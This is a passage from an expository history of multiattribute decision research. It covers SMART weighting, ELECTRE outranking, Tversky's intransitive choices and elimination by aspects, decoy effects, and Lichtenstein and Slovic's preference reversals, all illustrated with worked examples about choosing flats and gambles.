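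The participants first gave each application an overall rating from 0 to 100. They then worked through SMART, and later gave the same applications overall ratings again without being told they were repeats. Gardiner and Edwards compared the eight most conservationist participants with the other six, whose views ranged from moderate to strongly in favour of development. Disagreement between the two groups about particular applications accounted for 12% of the variation in the first overall ratings, but only 2% of the variation in the SMART scores.

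Edwards suggests that people who judge a building as a whole concentrate on the features that provoke their strongest opinions. Rating each attribute separately forces them to consider the rest, and they agree on many of these. If a conservationist and a developer give eight attributes equal weight, agree on seven and differ by 80 points on the eighth, their totals will differ by only ten points.

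This may be an improvement, but the arithmetic could also hide a real conflict. A conservationist who cares about density above all should give it nearly all the weight, and a tendency to spread weights too evenly would make that person look more moderate than they are. Nobody knows the participants' true weights, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right. Edwards reports that the groups still differed in the second round of intuitive ratings, much as they had in the first, so their opinions had not converged as their SMART scores had.

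Edwards nevertheless had high hopes for the method. He imagined a commission that would settle its weights in long public hearings and then publish them. Builders could work out in advance whether a plan would pass, and the commission would need hearings only for borderline cases. He thought this could cut costs by 90% or more, but knew of no public body that was trying it.

### Splitting an attribute

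If published weights decide which buildings are built, the wording of the commission's list of attributes matters. In 1988 Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt reported an experiment in which people weighted the same three objectives described at different levels of detail. An objective received more total weight when the experimenters split it into several attributes, although the weights of the parts should strictly add up to the weight of the whole.

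Suppose the person choosing a flat divides the commute into a morning and an evening journey. Each journey should get 15 of the original 30 points. If each gets 25 instead, the points for rent, the two journeys and size are 50, 25, 25 and 20, which add up to 120. The totals are then 50 for flat A, 55.8 for B and 58.3 for C. Flat C has moved from last place to first, although the person has learned nothing new about the flats.

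This matters more with long lists. When Edwards helped the US Office of Child Development plan its research for 1974, about 15 officials and academics drew up two lists, one of benefits to children and families and one of benefits to the agency. Each list had 35 or 40 goals before the group shortened it. How they merged or dropped goals could have affected the weights, even unintentionally.

The experiments on ranges described in the first section found a related error, that people change their weights too little when the range changes. People also change their weights when only the description changes. Both errors would arise if people gave each label on the list a roughly standard share of importance. Despite such findings, Wallenius, Dyer and colleagues (2008) observed in *Multiple Criteria Decision Making, Multiattribute Utility Theory* that researchers in the field had recently paid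 little attention to behavioural issues.

### Voting instead of adding

In France, Bernard Roy took a different approach to weights. Steuer and Zionts, in *Short MCDM History*, trace his ELECTRE methods to the mid-1960s, and Roy published the original version in 1968. The method compares options in pairs and treats the attributes as voters. Option a outranks option b if it passes two tests:

the weights of the attributes on which a is at least as good as b sum to at least s

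b is not better than a by more than the veto threshold on any attribute

Here the weights sum to one, and s is the majority required, such as 0.6. The veto prevents full compensation, because a large enough disadvantage on one attribute stops an option from outranking another, however many attributes favour it. Unlike Simon's aspiration levels, the veto applies to the gap between two options, not to either option's score alone.

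The weights are 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for commute and 0.2 for size. In each pair of the three flats, the cheaper one wins on rent and the more expensive one wins on commute and size, so both get a total weight of 0.5. Neither reaches 0.6, so the method cannot rank any of the flats against another. This is called incomparability, and it differs from indifference, in which the person finds two flats equally good.

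However, a weight in Roy's method is a share of the vote, not a rate of exchange, so the person might well choose different numbers. Suppose they give rent 0.4, commute 0.3 and size 0.3, require a majority of 0.6, and set a veto for rent differences of more than $400.

| Comparison | Votes | Extra rent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 0.6 to 0.4 | $250 | B outranks A |
| C against B | 0.6 to 0.4 | $250 | C outranks B |
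| C against A | 0.6 to 0.4 | $500 | Incomparable |

The method then selects a set of options in which none outranks another, and at least one outranks each option left out. Here the set contains A and C. C outranks B, so B is excluded, and A stays because only B outranks it. If somebody else rents C, the method selects B and rejects A. Whether A is selected over B therefore depends on whether C is available, even though A and C cannot be ranked against each other.

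Majority voting can also go round in a circle. Take three other flats and the same weights.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | $1,000 | 30 minutes | 50 m² |
| E | $1,100 | 40 minutes | 70 m² |
| F | $1,200 | 20 minutes | 60 m² |

D outranks E with 0.7 of the vote, E outranks F with 0.7, and F outranks D with 0.6. The analyst can treat all three as tied or raise the required majority to 0.65. Raising it breaks the circle but makes D and F incomparable.

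Wallenius and colleagues note that some European scholars contrast a French school, whose methods produce only a partial ordering, with an American one that includes Keeney and Raiffa. A partial ordering can accurately reflect the preferences of someone who has no settled view of how much rent a shorter commute is worth, but that person must still rent one flat or the other. The method avoids exchange rates but loses information as a result. A flat that is $1 cheaper gets the whole vote for rent, just like one that is $300 cheaper.

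Roy's method is less affected by the range problem, because adding a flat at $2,000 does not change how A, B and C compare with one another. Splitting an attribute can still change its result. If the person divides the commute in two and gives the attributes 50, 25, 25 and 20 points, as before, the votes on the three flats are no longer tied. Commute and size together now have 58% of the vote, so with a required majority of 0.55 and no veto, C outranks both of the others.

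## 1969 to 1972: Tversky's evidence against adding up each option

Roy's majority votes can rank three flats in a circle, as they did with D, E and F. A model that gives each option a single number and ranks options by that number cannot do this, because it implies transitive preferences. Such models include weighted sums, expected utility and Keeney's multiplicative form. If people reliably preferred D to E, E to F and F to D, none of these models could describe their choices, whatever the weights.

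Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for such people by starting from a simple rule that would make them choose in circles.

### Ignoring small differences

Suppose an employer thinks intelligence matters far more than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than three points, the employer hires the one with the higher score. Otherwise the employer treats them as equally intelligent and hires the more experienced one.

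| Applicant | IQ | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 106 | 6 years |
| Y | 109 | 4 years |
| Z | 112 | 2 years |

X and Y are three points apart, so the employer takes X for the extra experience. For the same reason the employer takes Y over Z. But X and Z are six points apart, so the employer takes Z over X, and the three preferences form a cycle.

This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. In *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, Manzini and Mariotti (2009) define x as better than y if the first criterion that distinguishes them ranks x higher by more than a fixed threshold. Without the threshold, the employer would rank the applicants by IQ alone and no circle could arise. The rule is also not compensatory, because no amount of experience makes up for four points of IQ.

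An employer who compares applicants two at a time may never notice that their preferences are circular. If the employer compares X with Y first and then the winner with Z, Z gets the job. Starting with Y and Z gives the job to X, and starting with X and Z gives it to Y. Tversky also repeated a standard argument that intransitive people are "money pumps": someone who will pay a little to swap x for y, y for z and z for x ends up with the original option and less money.

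### Gambles and college applicants

One circle proves little, because people change their minds. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, describe an experiment in which 53 people made the same 100 choices between gambles in each of five sessions. Only one of them chose identically throughout the last three. Tversky therefore asked each person to choose repeatedly, and counted x as preferred to y if the person chose it more than half the time. Writing P(x, y) for the probability of choosing x over y, transitivity then requires that

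if P(x, y) ≥ ½ and P(y, z) ≥ ½, then P(x, z) ≥ ½

which psychologists call weak stochastic transitivity.

The first experiment used five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared on a card that showed the prize in figures but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. A 25-cent difference in prize was obvious, but a 1/24 difference in the chance of winning was hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose by prize when the gambles were neighbouring and by the chance of winning when they were far apart.

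Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, and eight of them showed this pattern. Those eight returned for five weekly sessions, in which they made each of the ten possible choices 20 times. At the end of a session they played one of their chosen gambles for money. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the expected direction, and for five of them the violation was statistically significant at the 5% level in Tversky's test. One student explained that he took the higher prize when the chances were close and the better chance when they were not. Asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

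In the second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between imaginary college applicants, described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. In a preliminary session, 15 of the 36 mostly ignored small differences in ability and chose according to large ones. Tversky estimated how large a difference in ability had to be to decide each of these students' choices, and used the estimates to make up five new applicants. Two weeks later the 15 students compared all pairs of these applicants three times. Their choices were circular in 30.7% of the triples. Tversky estimated that people with transitive preferences who sometimes wavered would have made circular choices in 19.9% of the triples, and people following a lexicographic semiorder in 30.2%.

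The instructions somewhat encouraged students to use the rule. They stated that ability would naturally be the most important factor, that the other two had some value, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. A student who followed them could easily decide to ignore small differences in ability. When one participant saw his own circular choices, he said he must have made a mistake. After hearing the rule explained, he called it reasonable and thought he had probably used it before.

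### What selecting the participants does to the result

Tversky ran the main experiments only on people who had already shown the pattern in preliminary sessions. This selection could not create the violations by itself, because the students made a fresh set of choices afterward, and a transitive person who had passed by luck would not have kept making intransitive choices. Someone choosing at random would have passed the first preliminary session about 16% of the time. At that rate, about three of the 18 students would have passed, but eight did.

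Selection limits what the experiments show about people in general. The test rejected transitivity for five of the original 18 students (28%), and those five faced gambles designed to produce circular preferences. Tversky said his aim was to find out whether reliable intransitivity could be produced and under what conditions, and he left open how common it is.

In a further comparison, the results depended on the design of the gambles. Of 36 new students, 13 showed the preliminary pattern with the original gambles, six did when the steps in probability were twice as large, and eight did when the steps in the prize were ten cents instead of 25.

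Tversky thought that similar circular preferences occur outside the laboratory. In one example, a buyer plans to get the simplest model of a car for $2,089. Power steering raises the price to $2,167, and the difference seems negligible. The costs of a radio ($47) and power brakes ($64) seem negligible too. After several more additions the price is $2,593, and the buyer realises that the extras together are not worth $504. Buyers can easily miss such a circle because they seldom go back to an option they have rejected, or can explain the reversal as a change of mind.

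### Circles without ignored information

An employer who follows a lexicographic semiorder throws information away, since a two-point difference in IQ counts for nothing. One might think that people who used all the information would be transitive. Tversky proved that this is wrong, using a more general model in which a person compares two options attribute by attribute and then adds up the advantages and disadvantages:

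x ≿ y exactly when φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + ... + φₙ(uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)) ≥ 0

The function uᵢ gives the value of a level on attribute i, as in an additive model. The difference function φᵢ determines how much a gap in that value counts in the comparison. It is continuous and increasing, and a disadvantage counts as much as an equal advantage, so φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ). This is the additive difference model. If every φᵢ is a straight line, so that doubling a gap doubles its effect, the sum splits into one total for x and another for y, and the model is the ordinary weighted sum.

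Now suppose large gaps count more than in proportion. The scores below already include the weights, and each flat's scores add up to 120.

| Flat | Rent | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| H | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| J | 40 | 20 | 60 |

A person who adds up each flat's scores finds the three flats equally good. Another person compares the flats in pairs, squares the difference on each attribute, keeps its sign and adds the results. G beats H by 40 on rent and loses by 20 on each of the other two attributes, for a total of 1,600 − 400 − 400, or 800. H beats J by the same total because of its large advantage on commute, and J beats G because of its large advantage on size. The second person therefore prefers G to H, H to J and J to G, despite taking every difference into account and letting strengths make up for weaknesses.

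Tversky's theorem says when this can happen. With three or more attributes, preferences that fit the model are transitive if and only if every difference function is a straight line. With two attributes, the functions may curve, provided that they are the same apart from a change of scale:

φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive t

For example, if a person squares the gaps on both rent and commute, the larger gap still determines the choice, as it would in a sum. With only one attribute, the model is always transitive.

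The proof for three attributes works with ties. If x ties with y and y ties with z, transitivity requires x to tie with z. The gap between x and z on each attribute is the sum of the two smaller gaps, so the functions must satisfy

if Σφᵢ(αᵢ) = 0 and Σφᵢ(βᵢ) = 0, then Σφᵢ(αᵢ + βᵢ) = 0

and with three attributes only straight lines keep every such balance.

People have good reasons to compare options one attribute at a time. It is easier to judge the gap between two rents than to combine a rent with a commute, and this method immediately shows when one flat is slightly better in every respect. A house buyer can also let a better style cancel a worse location and then ask only whether a larger house is worth the extra money, much as Franklin struck out reasons of equal weight. In the 1970s, psychologists began to record which information people look at to see whether they compare options this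 way.

The theorem can't be used to predict how often circles will occur. If a difference function is only slightly curved, they may occur only among options that are almost equally good, and an experimenter who doesn't know the curve's shape may never find them. The seven earlier preference experiments that Tversky lists found no significant violations, but they could have missed such circles, so they are weaker evidence for a weighted sum than they seem.

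### Counting the true violations again

The statistical test in Tversky's first experiment overstated the evidence for his conclusion. He used a chi-square test designed for a hypothesis that fixes probabilities exactly, whereas weak stochastic transitivity only requires them to fall on the right side of one half. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne developed a test for such hypotheses and found a significant violation for only one of the eight students.

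The definition also has a difficulty, because a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having an intransitive preference. Suppose a person's ranking of three flats changes from day to day. On a third of days it is D, E, F, on another third it is E, F, D, and on the rest it is F, D, E. Each day's ranking is transitive. Over many days, though, the person chooses D over E, E over F, and F over D two-thirds of the time each, which violates weak stochastic transitivity.

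A stricter test asks whether any mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the choices. If so, then for any three options

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

The person with changing rankings passes, since two-thirds plus two-thirds minus one-third is exactly 1. The sixth student in Tversky's data looks harder to explain. That student chose a over b all 20 times, b over e 11 times and a over e four times, so the sum is 1.00 + 0.55 − 0.20 = 1.35, above the limit of 1. If a always ranked above b, it should have beaten e at least as often as b did. A gap at least this wide in that direction would occur by chance about once in 40 tries. That is suggestive, but anyone who searches eight students' results for the worst case should expect to find something like it.

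In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober applied the mixture approach to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies of intransitive choice. They found that many of these data sets were compatible with transitive preferences. But their approach treats repeated choices as independent, which is doubtful if someone settles on a preference and keeps it for a whole session. A mixture of many rankings is also flexible enough that some people with intransitive preferences will pass the test.

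Birnbaum (2010) tested the lexicographic semiorder directly with three new tests and found that few people's choices between gambles fitted any version of it. Very few people showed the circular preferences predicted by the priority heuristic, a related rule with extra features. The most common patterns matched Birnbaum's own model, which is transitive because it gives each gamble a single value.

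More recent evidence suggests that a minority of the cycles reflect intransitive preferences rather than noise. In 2023 Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Michele Garagnani used response times to distinguish the two, since people take longer to choose between options they like almost equally. In two data sets, they attributed 19% and 14% of the cycles they could classify to intransitive preferences.

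An economist who assumes transitivity will therefore be right about most people most of the time. Tversky doubted that his students were irrational. A rule that ignores small differences saves effort and usually gives a good answer, and it fails badly only when somebody has arranged the options to exploit it, as he had. That defence is plausible for occasional choices among flats, but less so for buying a car, because car salesmen routinely arrange the options they show buyers.

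### Two Beethovens and a Debussy

Even when people's choices are not circular, they often conflict with a simple model in which each option has a fixed total and a larger gap between totals makes the choice more certain. Under that model, a person who usually chooses x over y and y over z should choose x over z at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. Rieskamp and colleagues report violations in 25% of triples in an early study of gambles, 26% in a study with cigarettes as prizes, and 46% in one on celebrities. Some violations must be sampling error, because the condition is demanding, but many follow a pattern.

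In one of their examples, gamble A offers a 29% chance of $3, B a 5% chance of $17.50 and C a 9% chance of $9.70. The rate of preference was 59% for A over B and 72% for B over C, so the rate for A over C should have been at least 72%, but it was 51%. (The figures come from ratings of how strongly people preferred one gamble, which the reviewers converted into choices.) B and C have similar chances of winning, so people comparing them seem to concentrate on the prizes, where B looks much better. If so, the weight of the prize depends on which gambles a person is comparing, and no gamble has one fixed total.

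Similarity causes more trouble when there are three options at once. In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed a rule for such choices. Each option x has a positive value v(x), and the probability of choosing it from a set S is its share of the total:

P(x from S) = v(x) / Σ v(y), summed over every y in S

The rule implies that the odds between two options never depend on what else is available. Debreu objected in a review the following year. Suppose a person chooses a recording of Debussy's quartet over a recording of Beethoven's eighth symphony three times out of five. A second recording of the symphony has the same orchestra and a different conductor. The person doesn't care which conductor it is, and also chooses the Debussy over this second recording three times out of five.

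If all three recordings are on offer, the person should still choose the Debussy about three times out of five and divide the remaining choices between the two Beethovens. But under Luce's rule the values are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 2, so the probability of choosing the Debussy falls to 3/7, or 43%. Adding a second Beethoven recording would therefore make a person who prefers the Debussy to either Beethoven choose Beethoven more often than Debussy.

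Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) make the same objection with a yellow bus, a red bus and a train. Economists kept using the rule, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* that it is still widely used, often under the name of the multinomial logit model.

### Elimination by aspects

Tversky's answer, published in 1972, was to describe each option as a collection of aspects. An aspect is any feature an option either has or lacks, such as a garden or a rent below a certain limit. The person picks one aspect, with a probability proportional to its value, and drops every option that lacks it. The person then picks another aspect from those that still distinguish the remaining options, and continues until one option is left. Batley and Daly (2006), in *On the equivalence between elimination-by-aspects and generalised extreme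 value models of choice*, give the formula:

P(x from S) = Σ u(α) P(x from Sα) / Σ u(β)

The sum in the numerator covers the aspects α that x has, and Sα is the set of options in S that have α. The sum in the denominator covers every aspect β that belongs to at least one option in S. Both sums leave out aspects that all the options share, because those aspects eliminate nothing.

For the three flats from the first section, suppose the person cares about four aspects, with values of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

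| First aspect picked | Probability | Flats left |
|---|---|---|
| Rent at most $1,400 | 0.4 | A and B |
| Commute at most 45 minutes | 0.3 | B and C |
| Size at least 70 m² | 0.2 | C |
| Rent at most $1,100 | 0.1 | A |

If A and B are left, the $1,400 limit no longer separates them. B has the acceptable commute, worth 3, and A has the very low rent, worth 1, so the person chooses B three times out of four. If B and C are left, B has the acceptable rent, worth 4, and C has the large size, worth 2, so the person chooses B two times out of three. Overall, the person chooses B with a probability of 0.4 × 3/4 + 0.3 × 2/3, or 0.5, C with 0.3 and A with 0.2, which makes A the least likely choice even though it had the highest weighted sum.

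The model handles Debreu's example well. If the Debussy has a value of 3, the symphony 1.9, and each conductor 0.1, a person offered the Debussy and one Beethoven recording chooses the Debussy with probability 3/(3 + 1.9 + 0.1), or 60%. With all three on offer, the symphony's 1.9 counts once because the two Beethoven recordings share it. The probability of choosing the Debussy is then 3/5.1, or 59%, and each Beethoven gets about 21%. If the two Beethoven recordings had nothing in common and each had a value of 2, the probability of choosing the Debussy would be 3/7, or about 43%, as in Luce's rule. Luce's rule is the special case of the model in which options share no aspects that matter.

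Like Simon's satisficing, elimination needs no exchange rate between rent and travel time. It also doesn't require a search in a fixed order, since the person can drop many flats in one step. As with satisficing, though, an excellent flat can be rejected for narrowly missing one limit. Tversky described a television advertisement that exploited this weakness. An announcer laid out about two dozen eggs and a walnut to represent schools of computer programming. He then went through a series of questions chosen by the sponsor, removing the eggs for the schools that failed each one, until only the walnut was left.

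Elimination by aspects is not a theory of the circles Tversky had found in 1969. It implies moderate stochastic transitivity:

if P(x, y) ≥ ½ and P(y, z) ≥ ½, then P(x, z) is at least the smaller of the two

so a majority of choices can never go round in a circle. The model also forbids the pattern in the three gambles above, where the figure for A over C should have been at least 59% and was 51%. Carroll and De Soete, in *Spatial and Discrete Modeling of Pairwise Preferences*, defend the moderate condition as the realistic one, and illustrate their case with the data on celebrities.

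### Celebrities, applicants and dots

David Rumelhart and James Greeno collected those data in 1971. They showed 234 people the names of nine celebrities in pairs and asked which of the two they would rather spend an hour talking with. The nine were three politicians, including Lyndon Johnson and Harold Wilson, three athletes, and three actresses, including Sophia Loren, according to Wickelmaier in *Elimination-by-Aspects Models*. Rumelhart and Greeno compared Luce's rule with an earlier model by Frank Restle. Elimination by aspects reduces to Restle's model when there are only two options. For a choice between x and y, Restle's formula divides the value of the aspects that only x has by the total value of the aspects that only one of the two has, according to *Heuristic Choice Models*.

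To see why similarity matters, suppose that being a politician or an actress is worth 6, and that Johnson's other aspects are worth 2, Wilson's 1 and Loren's 1. Johnson and Wilson are both politicians, so the 6 they share drops out and Johnson wins with probability 2/3. Johnson and Loren share no aspects, so all of them count and Johnson wins with probability 8/15, or 53%. Wilson and Loren are each chosen half the time. Luce's rule cannot fit these three figures, because it implies that if Wilson and Loren tie, Johnson should beat them equally often.

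The real choices showed this kind of dependence, and Restle's model fitted them better than Luce's did. Wickelmaier fits the data with one value for each celebrity and one for each group, so the model needs only three more numbers than Luce's rule to fit 36 pairs. But the data combine the choices of 234 people. If some of them love sport and others politics, similar celebrities will compete for the same admirers, even if each person has one fixed value for every celebrity and never chooses by elimination.

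Tversky avoided this problem in 1972 by testing individuals over many sessions. They chose from sets of three gambles, three college applicants or three dot patterns, and two of the options in each set resembled each other. According to Exploring Economics' *the quirks of human decisions*, the model did better on the gambles and applicants than on the dots. This makes sense because a person judging which pattern has the most dots compares only one quantity and has no separate features to eliminate options by.

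These tests count against Luce's rule, but they are much weaker evidence against weighted sums. Suppose someone adds up scores for each recording and is in the mood for chamber music three days in five. On those days the Debussy has the highest total, and on the others one of the two Beethovens does. This person adds, and still chooses as Debreu expected. Batley and Daly prove that when the aspects form a tree, as with politicians, athletes and actresses, elimination by aspects gives exactly the same probabilities as a model in which people maximise utilities that vary at random, with those of similar options varying together. The equivalence does not hold when the groups overlap. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) went further and derived elimination by aspects from random utilities attached to the aspects. We therefore often cannot tell from choice frequencies whether people add or eliminate.

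### The decoy that should not help

A different effect is harder for both theories to explain. Suppose a person is choosing between flat A and flat C, and the agent adds a flat at $1,550 with a 15-minute commute and 75 square metres. C dominates the new flat, meaning it is better in every respect, so nobody should take the new one. A is cheaper but has a longer commute and less space, so it does not dominate the new flat. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that adding such a decoy raises the share of people who choose the option that dominates it. They tested products such as cars, beer and restaurants.

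Elimination by aspects implies regularity, which means that adding an option can never raise the probability of choosing one already there. The decoy has no aspect that C lacks, so it cannot help C to eliminate A. It can only survive some rounds alongside C and perhaps win. The same limit applies to someone who adds up scores with weights that vary from day to day. If C beats A on 40% of days, adding a third flat can lower C's share but cannot raise it.

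A weighted sum can produce the decoy effect only if the weights or scores depend on which options are present. In the first section, for example, adding a $2,000 flat that C dominated stretched the rent scale and lifted C from last place to first. People who don't adjust their weights for the range, like most of Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's students, could show the effect for that reason alone. Another explanation is that C being better than the decoy in every way gives people an easy reason to choose it.

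Researchers disagree about how general the decoy effect is. In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood (2013) had people judge the size of rectangles rather than choose between consumer goods. The decoy effect still appeared, along with the similarity effect and the compromise effect, in which an option gains when a new one makes it the middle choice. This would suggest that such effects arise in very basic comparisons. But in 2018 Mikhail Spektor, David Kellen and Jared Hotaling also used rectangles and found that a decoy could reduce how often people chose the option that dominated it.

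The evidence from consumer choices has weakened as well. Most of the studies that found the effect described each option by two numbers, such as a price and a quality rating. When experimenters let people taste drinks of different strengths, or showed them photographs of the views from apartments, the effect disappeared. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported in 2014 that only 11 of their 91 attempts to produce it had succeeded. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires people to notice the dominance easily and to have no strong preference beforehand. Their reply is reasonable and fits the failures with photographs, where nobody can see at a glance that one view is slightly worse than another in every respect. They also conceded that the effect may be small in many real markets. However, dominance is very easy to notice in a table of flats that lists rents, minutes and square metres.

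Walasek and Brown (2023) draw a much larger conclusion from findings of this kind. They argue that no universal scale of value lies behind everyday choices, and that people can compare options only in light of particular goals or states. Decoys show that the value people put on a flat can shift with the other flats on offer. That could also happen if people had a common scale and applied it badly, so decoys alone do not establish the larger conclusion.

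For someone who wants advice, the decoy's effect is a better argument for scoring flats than against it. A person who switches from A to C because of a third flat they would never rent has learned nothing about A or C. If they had scored A and C on a fixed scale, with weights chosen before seeing the third flat, those scores would stay the same when it appeared.

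## 1971 to 1979: preferences that change with the question and the task

Fixing a person's weights in advance protects them from decoys, but only if they would give much the same weights however the analyst asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that answers can depend on the question even with simple gambles. Many people choose one of two bets but put a higher price on the other.

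### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Three years earlier, the two psychologists had found that people choose between gambles mainly by the chances of winning and losing, but price them mainly by the sums of money. They therefore designed pairs of bets for which the two judgements would conflict, such as the following pair.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Expected value |
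|---|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| $ bet | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

The P stands for a high probability of winning, and the dollar sign for a large prize.

In the first experiment, 173 students imagined they could play such bets. They chose one from each pair, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each bet. Anyone who would rather play the P bet should ask at least as much for it as for the $ bet. But 127 of the students priced the $ bet higher in every pair from which they had chosen the P bet. They had rated those preferences as strongly as the ones that matched their prices, so indifference does not explain the reversals.

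In a second experiment, 66 students named the highest price they would pay for each bet. In a third, 14 students played for real money after long individual instructions and two chances to reconsider each answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic then ran the game at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where 44 players, seven of them casino dealers, completed 53 games with their own money (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). Each percentage below is a share of the occasions on which people had chosen the bet in question.

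| Setting | Chose the P bet, priced the $ bet higher | Chose the $ bet, priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| Imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| Real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |
| Las Vegas, favourable bets, selling prices | 81% | 10% |

In the real games, players had a reason to state honest prices. After the player named a price, a spin of the roulette wheel produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the player sold the bet for the offered amount, and otherwise the player had to play it. Naming too high or too low a price could only make the player miss a good offer or accept a bad one.

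Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price an attractive bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards for everything else, but not far enough. A P bet needs only a small adjustment, while a $ bet needs a large one. In the first experiment, students on average priced P bets 7 cents below their expected value and $ bets $3.56 above it. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, because they can compare the chances with each other and do the same with the prizes.

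Casino players might also have asked high prices because they enjoyed gambling and wanted to keep their bets. To check this, the experimenters included unfavourable bets, which players could pay to avoid. A player who wanted more action would offer little to get out of a bet, but players offered too much to get out of the bets with a large possible loss. When they had chosen such a bet over a milder one, they later gave the milder one the higher price 76% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the analysis leaves out about a third of the answers on unfavourable bets, mostly cases in which a player gave one bet in the pair a positive price and the other a negative one.

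### Could the reversals be mistakes?

People often change their minds about close choices. Rieskamp and colleagues report that people switch about a quarter of the time when offered the same pair of roughly equal gambles twice. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore asked whether carelessness alone could explain their results.

Suppose each person has one true preference in each pair, and that a proportion p of these preferences favour the P bet. People choose the wrong bet with probability r and price the bets in the wrong order with probability s. Let a be the share of cases in which the P bet wins both comparisons, d the share in which the $ bet wins both, b the share in which people choose the P bet but price the $ bet higher, and c the share with the opposite reversal. Then

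a + d − b − c = (1 − 2r)(1 − 2s)

ad − bc = p(1 − p)(1 − 2r)(1 − 2s)

Dividing the second line by the first removes both error rates and leaves p(1 − p). In the first experiment, a, b, c and d were 0.085, 0.425, 0.031 and 0.459, which would make p(1 − p) about 0.29. That is impossible, because p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, its value when p is one half. The other two experiments also give impossible values. The argument assumes that people who prefer the P bet make mistakes as often as people who prefer the $ bet. Without that assumption, errors could produce a lopsided pattern, but the large errors in pricing $ bets in particular would still need explaining.

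The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for real money. One of them, whose transcript Lichtenstein and Slovic made available, had chosen the P bet three times but finally priced it at 400 points and the $ bet at 550. Someone could sell this student the $ bet for 550 points, swap it for the P bet he prefers, and buy the P bet back for 400. He would then be 150 points poorer, with no bet to play, and the cycle could start again. Six of the 11 changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after the experimenter explained this money pump, and two refused. One student said his view of the $ bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

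### Economists try to remove the effect

Tversky's circular choices required carefully spaced options, but preference reversals appeared among experienced gamblers in a casino, and economists took them more seriously. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reports experiments by David Grether and Charles Plott that were "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". As Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference*, Grether and Plott drew up 13 criticisms and possible artefacts, including the suspicion that people behave oddly when the experimenters are psychologists. The reversals persisted even though they paid participants according to their decisions, let them declare two bets equal, and controlled for the order of the tasks and for bargaining habits.

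In 1982 Werner Pommerehne, Friedrich Schneider and Peter Zweifel raised the payoffs and still found many reversals. That year, Robert Reilly put the money on the desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses. The reversal rate fell somewhat, but Reilly conceded that the effect persisted.

Repetition in a market had more effect than higher stakes. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people price bets in an auction where the winner trades at the runner-up's price. By the fifth round, the systematic reversals had disappeared. People who repeatedly priced bets on their own had similar results to the auction group at first, but different results by the fifth round. Collins and James (2015) say more cautiously that the number of reversals fell.

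The auction results are encouraging for economists who study markets in which the same people trade the same goods many times. But repetition may have either helped people discover what the bets were worth to them or taught them to bid near the prices they saw others accept. People choosing a career or a site for a power station also don't have the five rounds with feedback that the bidders had.

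Some economists tried to defend transitivity by giving up the independence axiom. The method that makes honest pricing the best policy turns the stated price into part of a lottery, so if people violate the independence axiom, the best price to state may differ from what the bet is worth to them. This is a fair criticism of the games with roulette offers, but it doesn't apply to the first experiment, in which students just named a price and reversals were more common than in any of the others.

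### Two equal options

Slovic found a second case of preferences changing with the question while studying an old puzzle about how people choose between equally attractive options. *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives* (Slovic, 1974), a report published in a journal the following year, describes four experiments. In the largest, 101 people first made pairs of options equally attractive by filling in a missing number. One pair consisted of gift packages, such as $10 in cash with a $32 book of coupons, and $20 in cash with an $18 book. Later in the session, they had to choose between the options in each pair.

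Across ten pairs, people chose the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important 78% of the time. Had they settled ties at random, the figure would have been about 50%. It ranged from 64% for the athletes to 88% for the gift packages. The athletes were described by how many chin-ups and sit-ups they had done, which people thought nearly equally important. A week later, 80% of the answers were the same.

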